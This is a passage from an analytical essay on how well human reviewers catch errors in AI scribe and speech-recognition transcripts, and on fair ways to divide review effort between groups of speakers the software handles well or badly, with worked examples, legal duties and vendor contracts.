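The best evidence that review works comes from before AI scribes. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems had dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriber corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript from the audio and counted the errors left at each stage:

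| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriber | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

The transcribers removed about 91% of the clinically significant errors, and the doctors removed about half of those that remained. Both are net figures, since a reviewer can also introduce errors.

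Most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% came before the doctor saw the note, and AI scribes usually leave out the professional transcriber. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes in dentistry and other healthcare, cites the fall as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, but a hospital that relies on doctors alone shouldn't expect to match it.

Doctors might catch more than half of the errors in an uncorrected draft, because the errors that got past the transcribers were probably the hardest to spot. But the doctors in this study were checking their own words, while an AI scribe's draft also depends on the patient's words, which the doctor heard once. Memory also fades, and half of these doctors took almost a day or longer to sign after the transcriber returned the note.

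Even careful checkers miss errors. In a subset of 33 notes, two of the researchers' annotators found 329 errors between them, but only 171 of these were found by both. Most of the 158 that one annotator missed were small changes to everyday words, but 32 involved clinical information.

### How much clinicians change AI drafts

Far more studies have measured how much clinicians edit AI drafts than how many errors they catch. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for two months in 2024. In the 960 notes with usable data, they changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians, so how much a patient's note is corrected may depend heavily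 on the doctor.

Accepting a draft unchanged seems to be rarer over a longer period. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), only four of 207 clinicians left their drafts almost untouched. But that study measured changes between everyday and medical vocabulary, and a doctor can change "belly" to "abdomen" without noticing a wrong dose.

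Many edits concern clinical facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medications. One draft listed an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg. A reader with only the text might have suspected a mistake but couldn't have supplied the dose. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the study can't measure how many errors remained in unedited notes.

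Editing a note also doesn't necessarily improve it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviewed simulated patients by itself and drafted notes for a doctor to review. The doctors thought there was a clinically significant reason to edit 40% of the drafts or sections they reviewed. An independent panel then compared edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans. These doctors hadn't met the patients and had only the text to review, so doctors who had been present might have done better.

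A direct test of human review would plant known errors in draft notes and count how many the clinicians removed. Edit rates can't replace this test, because doctors may edit an accurate note for style or sign a note without correcting its errors.

### Why errors get past reviewers

The most obvious reason reviewers miss errors is lack of time. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026) estimated that reading all 248 notes drafted by a scribe would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. In the simulations cited in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

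A doctor checking a draft note against the 1,500-word transcript of a ten-minute visit would need about six minutes to read it at about 240 words a minute, the reading speed in the emergency study. Replaying the recording would take ten minutes. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) cites one study in which AI scribes saved 2.6 minutes per appointment and another in which they saved 34 seconds per note. Doctors who read every transcript in full would therefore spend more time on notes than they did before they had the scribe, so in practice most will check the draft against memory.

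Topaz and colleagues also warn that hospitals may respond to the expected savings by booking more patients. Andrews told TechTarget that reviewing had taken up the time saved. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026), a review of 32 studies, similarly found that work shifts from drafting to verifying.

People also trust fluent drafts too much. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated output, which psychologists documented in aviation long before language models. In the emergency study, clinicians added a median of 50 words per note, but in at least half the notes they deleted nothing from the draft. The drafts may have contained few false statements, which would be reassuring, or the clinicians may have looked for omissions but not errors. The study's results can't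 establish which explanation is correct.

Reviewers can easily miss omissions too, including the short answers that software often loses. Atiku and colleagues cite tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems failed to recognise more than 90% of sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which patients use to say yes and no. One clinician interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* said that edits to the history usually added which symptoms the patient had denied. Without the recording, nobody else could have restored those denials.

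Finally, dangerous errors are rare enough that a doctor gets little practice at finding them. Taylor and colleagues asked the physicians to rate 356 of their own drafts, and 19 (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would encounter about one such draft daily. A quick skim would be good enough for most of the others, so she has less reason to read the next one closely. If most of her patients speak in ways the software handles well, she may also skim the draft for a patient whose speech it handles badly.

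Errors that get past review can do serious harm. Topaz and colleagues describe two cases involving older speech recognition software. In one, the software transcribed "normal vascular flow" as "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. In the other, a mistake about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site.

### What clinicians report

Hospitals could learn about errors from the clinicians who correct them, but few clinicians report what they find. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that doctors at a large American hospital system submitted through their scribe's app. Over 16 months, the scribe recorded 50,123 encounters, and doctors commented on 467 of them (0.9%). Of the 470 doctors, 415 submitted no comments and one submitted 151.

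The comments show what kinds of error occur. Of those that the researchers classed as related to safety, 18.5% concerned wrong drug names, doses and instructions, and 9.5% concerned confusion about who had said what. The comments are much less useful for estimating how often errors occur. If 5.3% of these encounters had led to drafts with serious errors, as in the Davis pilot, there would have been about 2,700 such drafts. Even if every comment had concerned a serious error, the doctors would have reported fewer than one in five. The two hospitals' scribes may not have been equally accurate, but Dai and colleagues also point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it.

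Comparing the number of reports for different groups of patients would be even less reliable. The comments included a large cluster about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist wrote so many. If a hospital counted reports by patients' accents, the counts could likewise reflect which patients its most conscientious reporters saw.

### Catch rates for different speakers

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of the errors in some people's speech. Suppose the software makes ten consequential errors for one group of speakers and five for another. If a reviewer catches 80% of the errors for both groups, two remain for the first and one for the second, so the first group still has twice as many. If she catches only 60% for the first group and still 80% for the second, the first group has four times as many. A manager dividing review time between the groups would need to know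 both catch rates.

The best-known evidence comes from American courts, where a reporter's transcript becomes the official record. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, *Language*, 2019) tested Philadelphia court reporters on African American English. Reporters must be certified at 95% or 98% accuracy, but the certification doesn't test nonstandard dialects.

Jones and Kalbfeld, in a blog post also called *Testifying While Black*, describe the experiment. Nine native speakers recorded sentences taken from real speech, and 27 reporters, a third of the city's official pool, heard each sentence twice with ten seconds to write it down. The reporters said the audio was better than they were used to in court. These were the results:

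| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Words transcribed correctly | 82.9% |
| Sentences transcribed correctly | 59.5% |
| Transcriptions that changed who, what, when or where | 31% |
| Sentences paraphrased correctly | 33% |

One court reporter transcribed "He a delivery man" as "he's Larry, man". Another example, from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), is "That cop partner been got transferred". The stressed "been" means that the transfer happened long ago, but a court reporter wrote that a partner called Ben had been transferred. Some reporters got every word right and still misunderstood the sentence, so they couldn't have spotted an error that fit their misunderstanding.

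The experiment is strong evidence that certified court reporters can do badly on ordinary African American English. It doesn't measure a gap between groups, because the researchers compared the results with the certification standard rather than with the same reporters' accuracy on similar sentences in mainstream English. They also chose the sentences for their dialect features and played them without the context that a trial provides.

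Walker (2026), in *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, examines the private transcription services that American lawyers use. Both the human and the AI services made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally important ways. Human transcribers hired to correct the software may therefore miss the most errors in the speech where it makes the most. Amazon's transcribers seem to have had the same difficulty, since they disagreed more often about recordings from the neighbourhoods where the company's software performed badly.

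The reporters may simply have lacked training in the dialect or familiarity with it. They had trained mainly on the speech of lawyers and judges, and all told the researchers they wanted to improve. One white reporter understood the stressed "been" every time, so people can evidently learn these features.

Familiarity alone doesn't seem to be enough, though. The reporters said they regularly heard such voices in court, yet those with more years on the job didn't do significantly better, perhaps because nobody told them when they were wrong. Reporters are officially encouraged to ask speakers to clarify, but Jones and Kalbfeld say that in practice courts strongly discourage it. With only 27 reporters, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

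The evidence on court reporters who may know the dialect from home is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Black reporters, about a quarter of the sample, paraphrased better and made fewer syntax mistakes. Jones and Kalbfeld say the Black reporters didn't significantly outperform white reporters, and found only weak evidence that they understood the accents better but still struggled with the grammar. A quarter of the sample is about seven people, too few to settle the question.

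Jones has helped a company develop a training course on nonstandard dialects for transcribers. The course will probably help with grammar, because the study's 13 features are few enough to teach, but he doesn't report testing reporters before and after it. *More Than What Meets the Ear* (Alger, 2021) proposes testing court reporters' competence in common dialects. A hospital or police force could test its reviewers the same way and use the results to decide which recordings each of them should check.

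For doctors who were present, the effect could go either way. A doctor who misunderstood her patient will approve a note that contains the same misunderstanding. But she can ask him to repeat himself, and she may read the draft note more carefully because she expects mistakes. Some of the clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* now recap the visit aloud at the end. This gives the software a second chance to record the facts, in a voice it may recognise better, and lets the patient correct the doctor. According to the study, using medical jargon for the software's benefit could confuse patients, particularly those with limited English.

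### Legal duties to review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable these overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

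The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education and parts of law enforcement. Software that scores recorded job interviews is therefore much more likely to be covered than a tool that only drafts clinical notes, unless that tool also counts as a regulated medical device.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias is misplaced because it falls only on the provider. Over-reliance depends partly on the software's design, but also on how an employer organises the work, for example whether a doctor has one minute or five to check a note. Awareness may not be enough in any case, since a doctor who knows about automation bias may still be too busy to check the note properly. Laux and Ruschemeier add that over-reliance would be hard to prove, because somebody would have to establish what the right output was. For a transcript, that becomes nearly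 impossible once the organisation has deleted the audio.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. It recommends a second layer of oversight, in which someone monitors results across many cases, including fairness between groups. A doctor who corrects one note at a time can't monitor results this way.

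The duties on the Act's listed high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so an employer should check the current timetable before treating Article 14 as binding.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in American health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 federal rule implementing it, a qualified human translator must review a provider's machine translation when the text is critical to the rights or care of a patient with limited English, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text is complex or technical. The requirement took effect in July 2024, but the government can amend it, so hospitals should check the current text.

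The rule clearly covers discharge instructions that software has translated into Spanish. It's less clear whether it covers an English note that a scribe drafts from a conversation in Spanish, because the software translates and summarises in one step and the note is mainly for clinicians. If the rule does cover such notes, the signature of a doctor who speaks only English wouldn't be enough. The translation requirement doesn't protect patients who speak African American English, or English with a strong accent, because the software isn't translating from another language.

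## Rules for dividing review effort between groups of speakers

Suppose a clinic uses an AI scribe for 1,000 visits a month. Patients in group A, whose speech the software handles well, make 800 of the visits, and patients in group B, whose speech it handles badly, make the other 200. Consequential errors occur in 5% of group A's notes and 15% of group B's, with at most one per note. The clinic can review 200 notes a month. A reviewer compares each note with the recording and finds 80% of the errors in the notes she checks from either group. She can't tell in advance which notes contain errors, so she picks at random within each group.

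The figures are invented, and the threefold ratio is larger than most audits have found even for word errors. A clinic could replace them with its own. Before any review there are 70 errors, 40 in group A's notes and 30 in group B's. The table gives the average number that remain under different ways of dividing the reviews:

| Division | Reviews of A | Reviews of B | Errors left in A | Errors left in B | Total left |
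|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 40 (5.0%) | 30 (15.0%) | 70 |
| Same share of each group | 160 | 40 | 33.6 (4.2%) | 25.2 (12.6%) | 58.8 |
| Same number for each group | 100 | 100 | 36 (4.5%) | 18 (9.0%) | 54 |
| Group B only | 0 | 200 | 40 (5.0%) | 6 (3.0%) | 46 |
| Equal error rates afterwards | 31 | 169 | 38.8 (4.85%) | 9.7 (4.86%) | 48.5 |

The arithmetic can't settle which division is right, because that depends on what the clinic thinks review is for.

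### Equal treatment

The simplest rule is to check the same share of each group's notes, here 20%, on the principle that the clinic should treat everyone alike. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know or guess which patients belong to group B, because a clerk can draw notes at random from the whole pile. Every patient has the same chance of a check, and every patient whose note contains an error has the same 16% chance that a reviewer will correct it. A clinic could also start without first measuring its errors.

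However, reviewers spend 160 of their 200 reviews on a set of notes where only one in twenty contains an error, and group B's error rate is still three times group A's afterwards.

"Alike" can also mean several things. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, study how to share out scarce resources such as specialist appointments. One of their proposals is to ignore the people the available resources could not have reached. If the clinic spent all its reviews on one group, it could correct 8 of group A's 40 errors or 24 of group B's 30. Making the same fraction of these achievable corrections in each group means 100 reviews each, which leaves 54 errors.

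People seem to prefer shares that match the population. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) asked 144 Americans how a city should divide free rides to court between Black and white residents when Black residents' rides cost more because they lived farther away. The most common choice was to match each group's share of the population, and only 19% chose the division that would get the most people to court. That division gave Black residents only about 30% of the rides, so some respondents probably rejected it out of concern for the group that was already worse off. In the clinic, the most efficient division favours the badly served group, so the same people might choose differently there.

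### Least total harm

Another view is that an error matters equally whoever's note it is in, so the clinic should prevent as much harm as it can. To find out where the next review should go, consider what a reviewer achieves by opening one note at random. There is some chance that it contains an error, some chance that she finds it, and some amount of harm that her correction prevents. On average:

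Harm prevented by one review = error rate × catch rate × harm per error

If every error does the same harm, counted as 1, a review is worth 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for group A and 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 for group B. On average, reviewers must check 25 of group A's notes to correct one error, but only about eight of group B's. The clinic should therefore check all of group B's notes before any of group A's, which with these figures uses the whole budget.

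If a 201st review were possible, it should go to group A. After one review, group B's notes would have an error rate of 3.0%, so even a second reviewer who found 80% of the remaining errors would catch an average of only 0.024 errors per note.

The result is sensitive to the catch rate. Reviewers may find a smaller share of the errors in group B's speech, as court reporters' trouble with African American English suggests. Reviewing group B is better only while

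0.15 × B's catch rate > 0.05 × 0.8

so B's catch rate has to be above about 27%. Suppose it is 20%. All 200 reviews then correct only 6 errors if they go to group B and 8 if they go to group A. The rule reverses, and a clinic that followed it would leave the badly served group with an error rate of 15%.

A better response would be to improve the reviewers. If training, or hiring people who know the dialect, raised the catch rate for group B from 20% to 50%, the same 200 reviews would correct 15 errors. Correcting 15 errors in group A would take 375 reviews. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a more technical way to handle unequal reviewers. Its system learns when to pass a case to a person, and it sent them cases from two groups at different rates to counteract their bias. This makes better use of a biased reviewer, but it doesn't help the people whose cases the reviewer handles badly.

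A manager could also get more reviews by giving each one less time. With 400 quicker reviews, the clinic could check all of group B's notes and 200 of group A's, but this would beat 200 careful reviews only if the catch rate stayed above 60%. There is some reason to doubt that it would. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on patent examiners, who searched less and approved more applications, of lower average validity, after promotions that cut the hours allowed for each one.

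The harm each error does matters as much as the rate at which reviews catch errors. If group A's patients were mostly having cancer treatment and group B's mostly had colds, an error in group A's notes might do more than three times as much harm as one in group B's, in which case the reviews should go to group A.

### Equal outcomes

Patients have to live with the errors in their notes, and most of them will never know whether anyone checked. On this view, the clinic should aim for equal error rates after review. If it gives *b* reviews to group B and the rest to group A, the rates are equal when

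(30 − 0.12*b*) ÷ 200 = (40 − 0.04 × (200 − *b*)) ÷ 800

which gives *b* ≈ 169. Both groups end up with errors in about 4.85% of their notes.

Equal error rates are a poor goal in some fields. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of screening for diabetes, which is more common among Asian Americans than white Americans. Screening everyone above the same sensible risk threshold misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. To make the two rates equal, doctors would have to screen some white patients who don't need it and skip some Asian patients who do. But the researchers single out speech recognition as a field where comparing error rates by race is useful, because one wouldn't generally expect some groups' speech to be much harder to transcribe. That is probably the strongest argument for equal outcomes here, since no one's health depends on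 another group having worse notes.

Bachmat and Livni Navon define the price of fairness as what the most efficient division achieves divided by what the fair one achieves. The most efficient division corrects 24 errors and the equal-outcomes division corrects 21.5, so the price of fairness is about 1.1. For equal shares it is 2.1. The ratio can be much higher when the decision-maker knows more about one group than the other. If the software could flag group A's errors accurately but not group B's, a clinic that insisted on equal outcomes might have to use nearly all its reviews searching group B's notes at random.

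Strict equality has a problem that philosophers call levelling down. If reviewers catch only half of group B's errors, checking every one of its notes would still leave 15 errors, a rate of 7.5%, against 5% for group A. Equalizing the rates would then require adding 20 errors to group A's notes. No clinic would do this deliberately, but *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) shows that many methods for making software fairer do something similar. Its examples from outside computing include Jackson, Mississippi, which closed its public swimming pools when ordered to desegregate them, a decision the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971.

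### Priority to the worst off

The usual remedy for levelling down is to focus on how badly off people are rather than on the gaps between them. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) distinguishes two versions of this approach. Maximin allows inequality if it benefits the worst-off group. Prioritarianism maximizes total benefit, but gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

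In the original example, maximin gives the same answer as equal outcomes, because giving group B more or fewer than 169 reviews raises one group's error rate above 4.85%. The two rules differ when reviewers catch only half of group B's errors. Maximin then assigns all 200 reviews to group B, which still leaves group A with better notes.

The prioritarian rule in effect multiplies the value of a review for group B by some weight. In the original example, a weight above 1 changes nothing because group B already comes first. The weight can matter when reviewers are bad at catching group B's errors. If they catch only 20% of them, a review corrects an average of 0.03 errors for group B and 0.04 for group A, so a weight above 1.33 sends the reviews back to group B. The clinic would then correct 6 errors instead of 8. Someone who thinks group B's patients have had worse care all their lives might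 accept that loss, but probably wouldn't accept correcting one error instead of 8.

The clinic must decide what "worst off" refers to. If it refers only to errors, group B stops being the worst off after 169 reviews. If it refers to people's health or their past treatment, group B may still have priority at the 200th review. Measuring the benefits of review instead of the errors left would be a serious mistake. Bachmat and Livni Navon's version of maximin is based on how many people in each group the resource successfully reaches. Applied to the clinic, it would equalise corrections per patient, and group A would need about 185 of the 200 reviews because it has so few errors to correct.

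### A minimum standard for everyone

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with what they call minimum rate constraints. Every group must reach an acceptable level, and one group may be made worse off only if this is necessary to help another. If the clinic decides that no group should have errors in more than 5% of its notes, group B needs 167 reviews and group A needs none. The clinic can use the remaining 33 reviews as it likes.

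Unlike the other rules, which only divide a given budget, this one can show that the budget is too small. A 4% limit would take 200 reviews for group A and 184 for group B. The clinic has only 200 in total, so it must pay for 184 more, get better software or admit that it can't meet its own standard.

Choosing the limit is difficult, and the theory doesn't help much. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that calling for a minimum also doesn't settle what should reach it. A 5% limit on each group's average would still allow some people in the group to have errors in most of their notes. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) states the underlying principle in terms of individuals, so that each person receives a resource if and only if they need it. But the clinic can't be sure that a note needs correcting until somebody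 has checked it.

For most clinics, it seems most sensible to meet a minimum standard for every group first, then use any remaining reviews to minimize total harm. In the example, the minimum standard adds no errors, because giving all 200 reviews to group B meets the 5% limit for both groups and also leaves the fewest errors.

### The argument for checking group B more

Apart from equal treatment, these rules all give group B much more than its 20% share. The argument has four premises:

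1. Group B's notes contain consequential errors more often.
2. Reviewers can find enough of those errors.
3. An error does group B's patients at least as much harm.
4. A review is not itself a burden that outweighs its benefits.

If all four premises are true, moving reviews from group A to group B prevents more harm. Weaker premises would also support this conclusion. For instance, if reviewers catch the same share of errors in both groups' notes, the move would still prevent more harm as long as errors in group B's notes do more than a third as much harm as errors in group A's.

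The first premise is the most doubtful for finished notes. Recognisers make more errors for some speakers, but the British simulation with accented voices found no significant difference in the notes. It was too small to rule one out. Suppose the clinic is wrong, and 7% of notes contain an error in both groups. A review then removes as many errors on average in either group, so 58.8 errors remain however the clinic divides the reviews. But giving all the reviews to group B would create an inequality, leaving errors in 7% of group A's notes and 1.4% of group B's.

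Even if the first premise is true, it only describes averages. In the example, 170 of group B's 200 notes have no error, and 40 of the 70 errors are in group A's notes. A man in group A who mumbles into a cheap phone may have a worse transcript than anyone in group B, and no reviewer will look at it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that reviewers who checked the 5% of hiring decisions with the highest individual bias scores found 55% of the candidates whom the software had harmed. Choosing by group found 6%, no better than choosing at random.

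That is a strong argument against relying on groups when a good individual signal exists, but it is weaker when there isn't one. Group membership worked better in the clinic than in the hiring test, since checking group B finds errors three times as often as checking group A. Leaving out group information can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes data, a risk model that ignored race would have missed nearly 14% of Asian patients, people who would have benefited from screening.

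A clinic that sorts patients by group has to record each patient's group, and some patients will resent it. In the US, explicit use of race also faces legal scrutiny that is very hard to satisfy.

The third premise is plausible but unproven. Topaz and colleagues suggest that documentation errors may disproportionately harm patients who are less able to speak up for themselves. A patient with limited English may find it harder to notice a wrong note and get it changed.

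### Delay and exposure

Review also burdens the patient, though this fourth premise is easy to overlook because checking a note sounds like a favour. A second person listens to a private conversation, the clinic has to keep the recording for longer, and the note may arrive late. If all 200 reviews go to group B, 24 of its patients get a corrected note. The other 176 bear these burdens without getting a correction, and nobody in group A bears them.

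Suppose this burden is one-twentieth as bad as an uncorrected error. Reviewing one of group B's notes prevents 0.12 of an error's harm on average and imposes a burden of 0.05, so it is worth doing. Reviewing one of group A's notes prevents only 0.04 and imposes the same burden, so it does more harm than good. A burden that is the same for everyone therefore doesn't weaken the case for preferring group B, though it may remove the case for checking group A at all. In this example, the preference reverses only if the burden is heavier for group B by more than 0.08, as it might be for refugees who fear that the recording will reach the authorities, or for people in a small community where the reviewer may know them.

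*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) proves that if tax auditors catch the same share of cheats in two groups, and wrongly select the same share of honest taxpayers, they will generally audit the group with more misreporting more often. The honest members of that group bear a burden and get nothing in return, whereas a clinical review is at least supposed to benefit the patient. The benefit to the speaker is less clear when reviewing a police interview, where a corrected transcript might help to convict them, so a police force would need a stronger justification for checking one group's recordings more.

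A clinic can reduce the burden that review places on patients. American rules on language assistance in healthcare are a reasonable model, although they cover only people with limited English. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (as of July 2026) requires the help to be free, accurate and timely and to protect the patient's privacy, and patients can decline it. The clinic could also release the note immediately, marked as unchecked, and correct it later, although a specialist might act on an error in the meantime.

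### Group A's errors

If the clinic checks only group B, 40 of the 46 remaining errors are in group A's notes. A patient in group A could reasonably complain that the clinic chose to leave her with a 5.0% chance of a wrong note and patients in group B with a 3.0% chance.

Her notes are no worse than they would be without any review, but compared with equal shares, group A has 6.4 more errors and group B has 19.2 fewer. This isn't levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, because each review given to group B is one that group A can't have. The complaint is stronger for the last 31 reviews, since group B's notes would be as good as group A's without them. Moving those reviews to group A would correct 1.2 errors there and leave 3.7 uncorrected in group B's notes. A clinic worried about losing its patients' support might reasonably accept the extra 2.5 errors.

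### Review as a substitute for repair

The most serious objection is that extra review could make a bad product acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring human oversight helps agencies justify adopting flawed systems and shifts the blame from the leaders who chose them to frontline staff with little power. The clinic's statistics could also help justify flawed software. After 200 reviews, group B's final notes are better than group A's, so a manager who looks only at final notes would think the software worked better for group B.

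Repairing the system would also save a lot of review work. If the vendor reduced group B's error rate from 15% to 10%, the group's notes would contain 10 fewer errors a month before any review. To correct that many errors, the clinic would have to pay for 83 reviews of group B's notes every month.

Naito makes a related argument about patent offices and scientific journals, where anybody can submit AI-written material. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they can't keep up. This doesn't apply directly to a clinic, which controls how many patients it sees, and Naito excludes that kind of setting.

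The clinic should still check group B's notes until better software is available. It should also record error rates both before and after review, and send both to the vendor. With patients' permission, the corrected transcripts could provide the training data that the recogniser lacked.

### Not using the tool for some speakers

A clinic could avoid the problem by using the scribe only for group A. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, call this selective deployment and compare it with releasing a tool for everyone and with delaying it until it works for everyone. Their first case is a Cambridge model that predicts how breast cancer will progress. Its developers trained it on data from almost a million women and left men out because there were too few male patients to learn from. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right because the model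 helped women immediately and left men no worse off, whereas a model that guessed about men could have harmed them.

They are more cautious about a skin-cancer app that works badly on dark skin, because past injustice may partly explain why the data are missing. They would still allow selective release if the app would otherwise harm dark-skinned patients, provided the developer is open about it and urgently gathers the missing data, and the excluded patients get good care by other means. They admit that companies might lose their incentive to serve minorities, and want regulators to check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and a timely plan to end it.

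On these numbers, this option looks surprisingly good for AI scribes. If doctors wrote group B's notes themselves, reviewers could spend all their time on group A, leaving 32 errors there. The total would be below 46 as long as doctors made consequential errors in fewer than 7% of the notes they wrote. The option might also save time. At the modest savings that Topaz and colleagues cite, doctors would spend two to nine more hours in total on 200 visits without the scribe, while listening to 200 ten-minute recordings takes 33 hours. Reviewers' time is cheaper than doctors', and doctors value a scribe for more than the minutes it saves, but a tool that needs a full check of every note may not be worth using.

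The ethical case for exclusion is weaker here than for breast cancer. Vandersluis and Savulescu set a lower bar for exclusion when the missing data cannot be collected soon, but developers can record more speakers of a dialect whenever they choose to pay for it. *Generalization*, an article on AI tools for patients, warns that excluding people by social rather than biological group may perpetuate injustice. Somebody at reception would also have to decide who sounds like group B. The doctor would then type while patients in that group talk, but give other patients her full attention.

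### Letting speakers refuse the tool or correct the record

Leaving the choice to patients avoids sorting them by accent. Maxim Topaz, who led the work on the risks of AI scribes, told Shryock in *Are AI scribes safe?* (2025) that clinicians should ask permission and be prepared to go on without the tool. His suggested wording explains the recording and promises confidentiality, but doesn't mention that the software may make more errors with some accents. Patients who don't know this have less basis for deciding whether to refuse. A clinic that measured its error rates could tell patients how they differ by accent.

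Topaz also recommends asking patients whether their notes reflect what they discussed. This takes little effort and could catch errors that no reviewer would recognise, such as a wrong date for when a pain began. But it can widen the gap between groups' error rates. Suppose that patients who read their notes correct half the errors in them, and that 30% of group A's patients read theirs but only 10% of group B's do, perhaps because the notes are in their second language. Group A's patients would correct 6 errors and group B's only 1.5. Group B's error rate would rise from 3 times group A's to almost 3.4 times.

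Patients' corrections are therefore a useful addition to review but a poor replacement for it. A clinic that relied on them instead would be asking the people its software serves worst to fix the software's errors without pay.

### Making the vendor pay

Current contracts mostly put the cost on the clinic. Medical Economics (2026) reports that most contracts require the doctor to sign off on all output and include broad disclaimers of liability. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*, most AI vendors refuse to guarantee accurate output. Healthcare Dive found no public malpractice case involving an AI scribe, so the courts have said little about how to divide the blame. *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers possible claims against clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers.

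A contract could reverse this by having the vendor pay for enough reviews to bring every group's error rate down to 5%. In the example, that means 167 reviews a month, or $1,670 at an invented price of $10 each. If the vendor halved group B's error rate to 7.5%, it would pay $840, and at 5% it would pay nothing. Repairing the recogniser would therefore save the vendor money.

Someone independent would have to measure the error rates. Estimating a 15% rate to within five percentage points requires reviewing about 200 notes, which is all that group B produces in a month. Topaz suggests a more modest step, a contract that requires regular performance reports broken down by demographic group.

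Vendors could respond by raising prices, which would spread the cost over all their customers and seems fair enough. They could also refuse to sell to clinics with many patients like those in group B, or exclude those patients in the terms of use. That would again be selective deployment, but without the openness and promise of inclusion that Vandersluis and Savulescu require. A contract would need to forbid this, and a small clinic probably couldn't get such a term without help from a regulator or a large group of buyers.

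## Choosing which recordings to review

The clinic's reviewer picked notes at random within each group, so she spent most of her time on notes with nothing wrong. Even in group B, 85% of the notes had no consequential error. She would correct more errors if some signal pointed her to the notes, or the passages within them, that were most likely to be wrong. Some hospitals already have people double-check their scribes' transcripts, according to Axios. There are four main ways to choose which ones to check:

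| Signal | What it finds | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Words the software almost transcribed differently | Words the software left out, and mistakes with high scores | Little computing, but many flagged words are correct |
| Group or declared language | Every type of error, among speakers the software handles badly | Errors in everyone else's notes | A question to each patient, and many full checks of correct notes |
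| Content, such as drug names | Errors in the facts that matter most | Terms the software replaced with ordinary words | A short check per note, if the reviewer can jump to the right part of the audio |
| Random sampling | Every type of error, for every type of speaker | Most errors, because it covers a small share of notes | Many full checks of correct notes |

### How reliable confidence scores are

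A recogniser assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes. Many products turn these probabilities into a confidence score for each word, usually between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the words that score 0.8 are correct. A hospital could have a person check the words that score below a threshold, such as 0.7.

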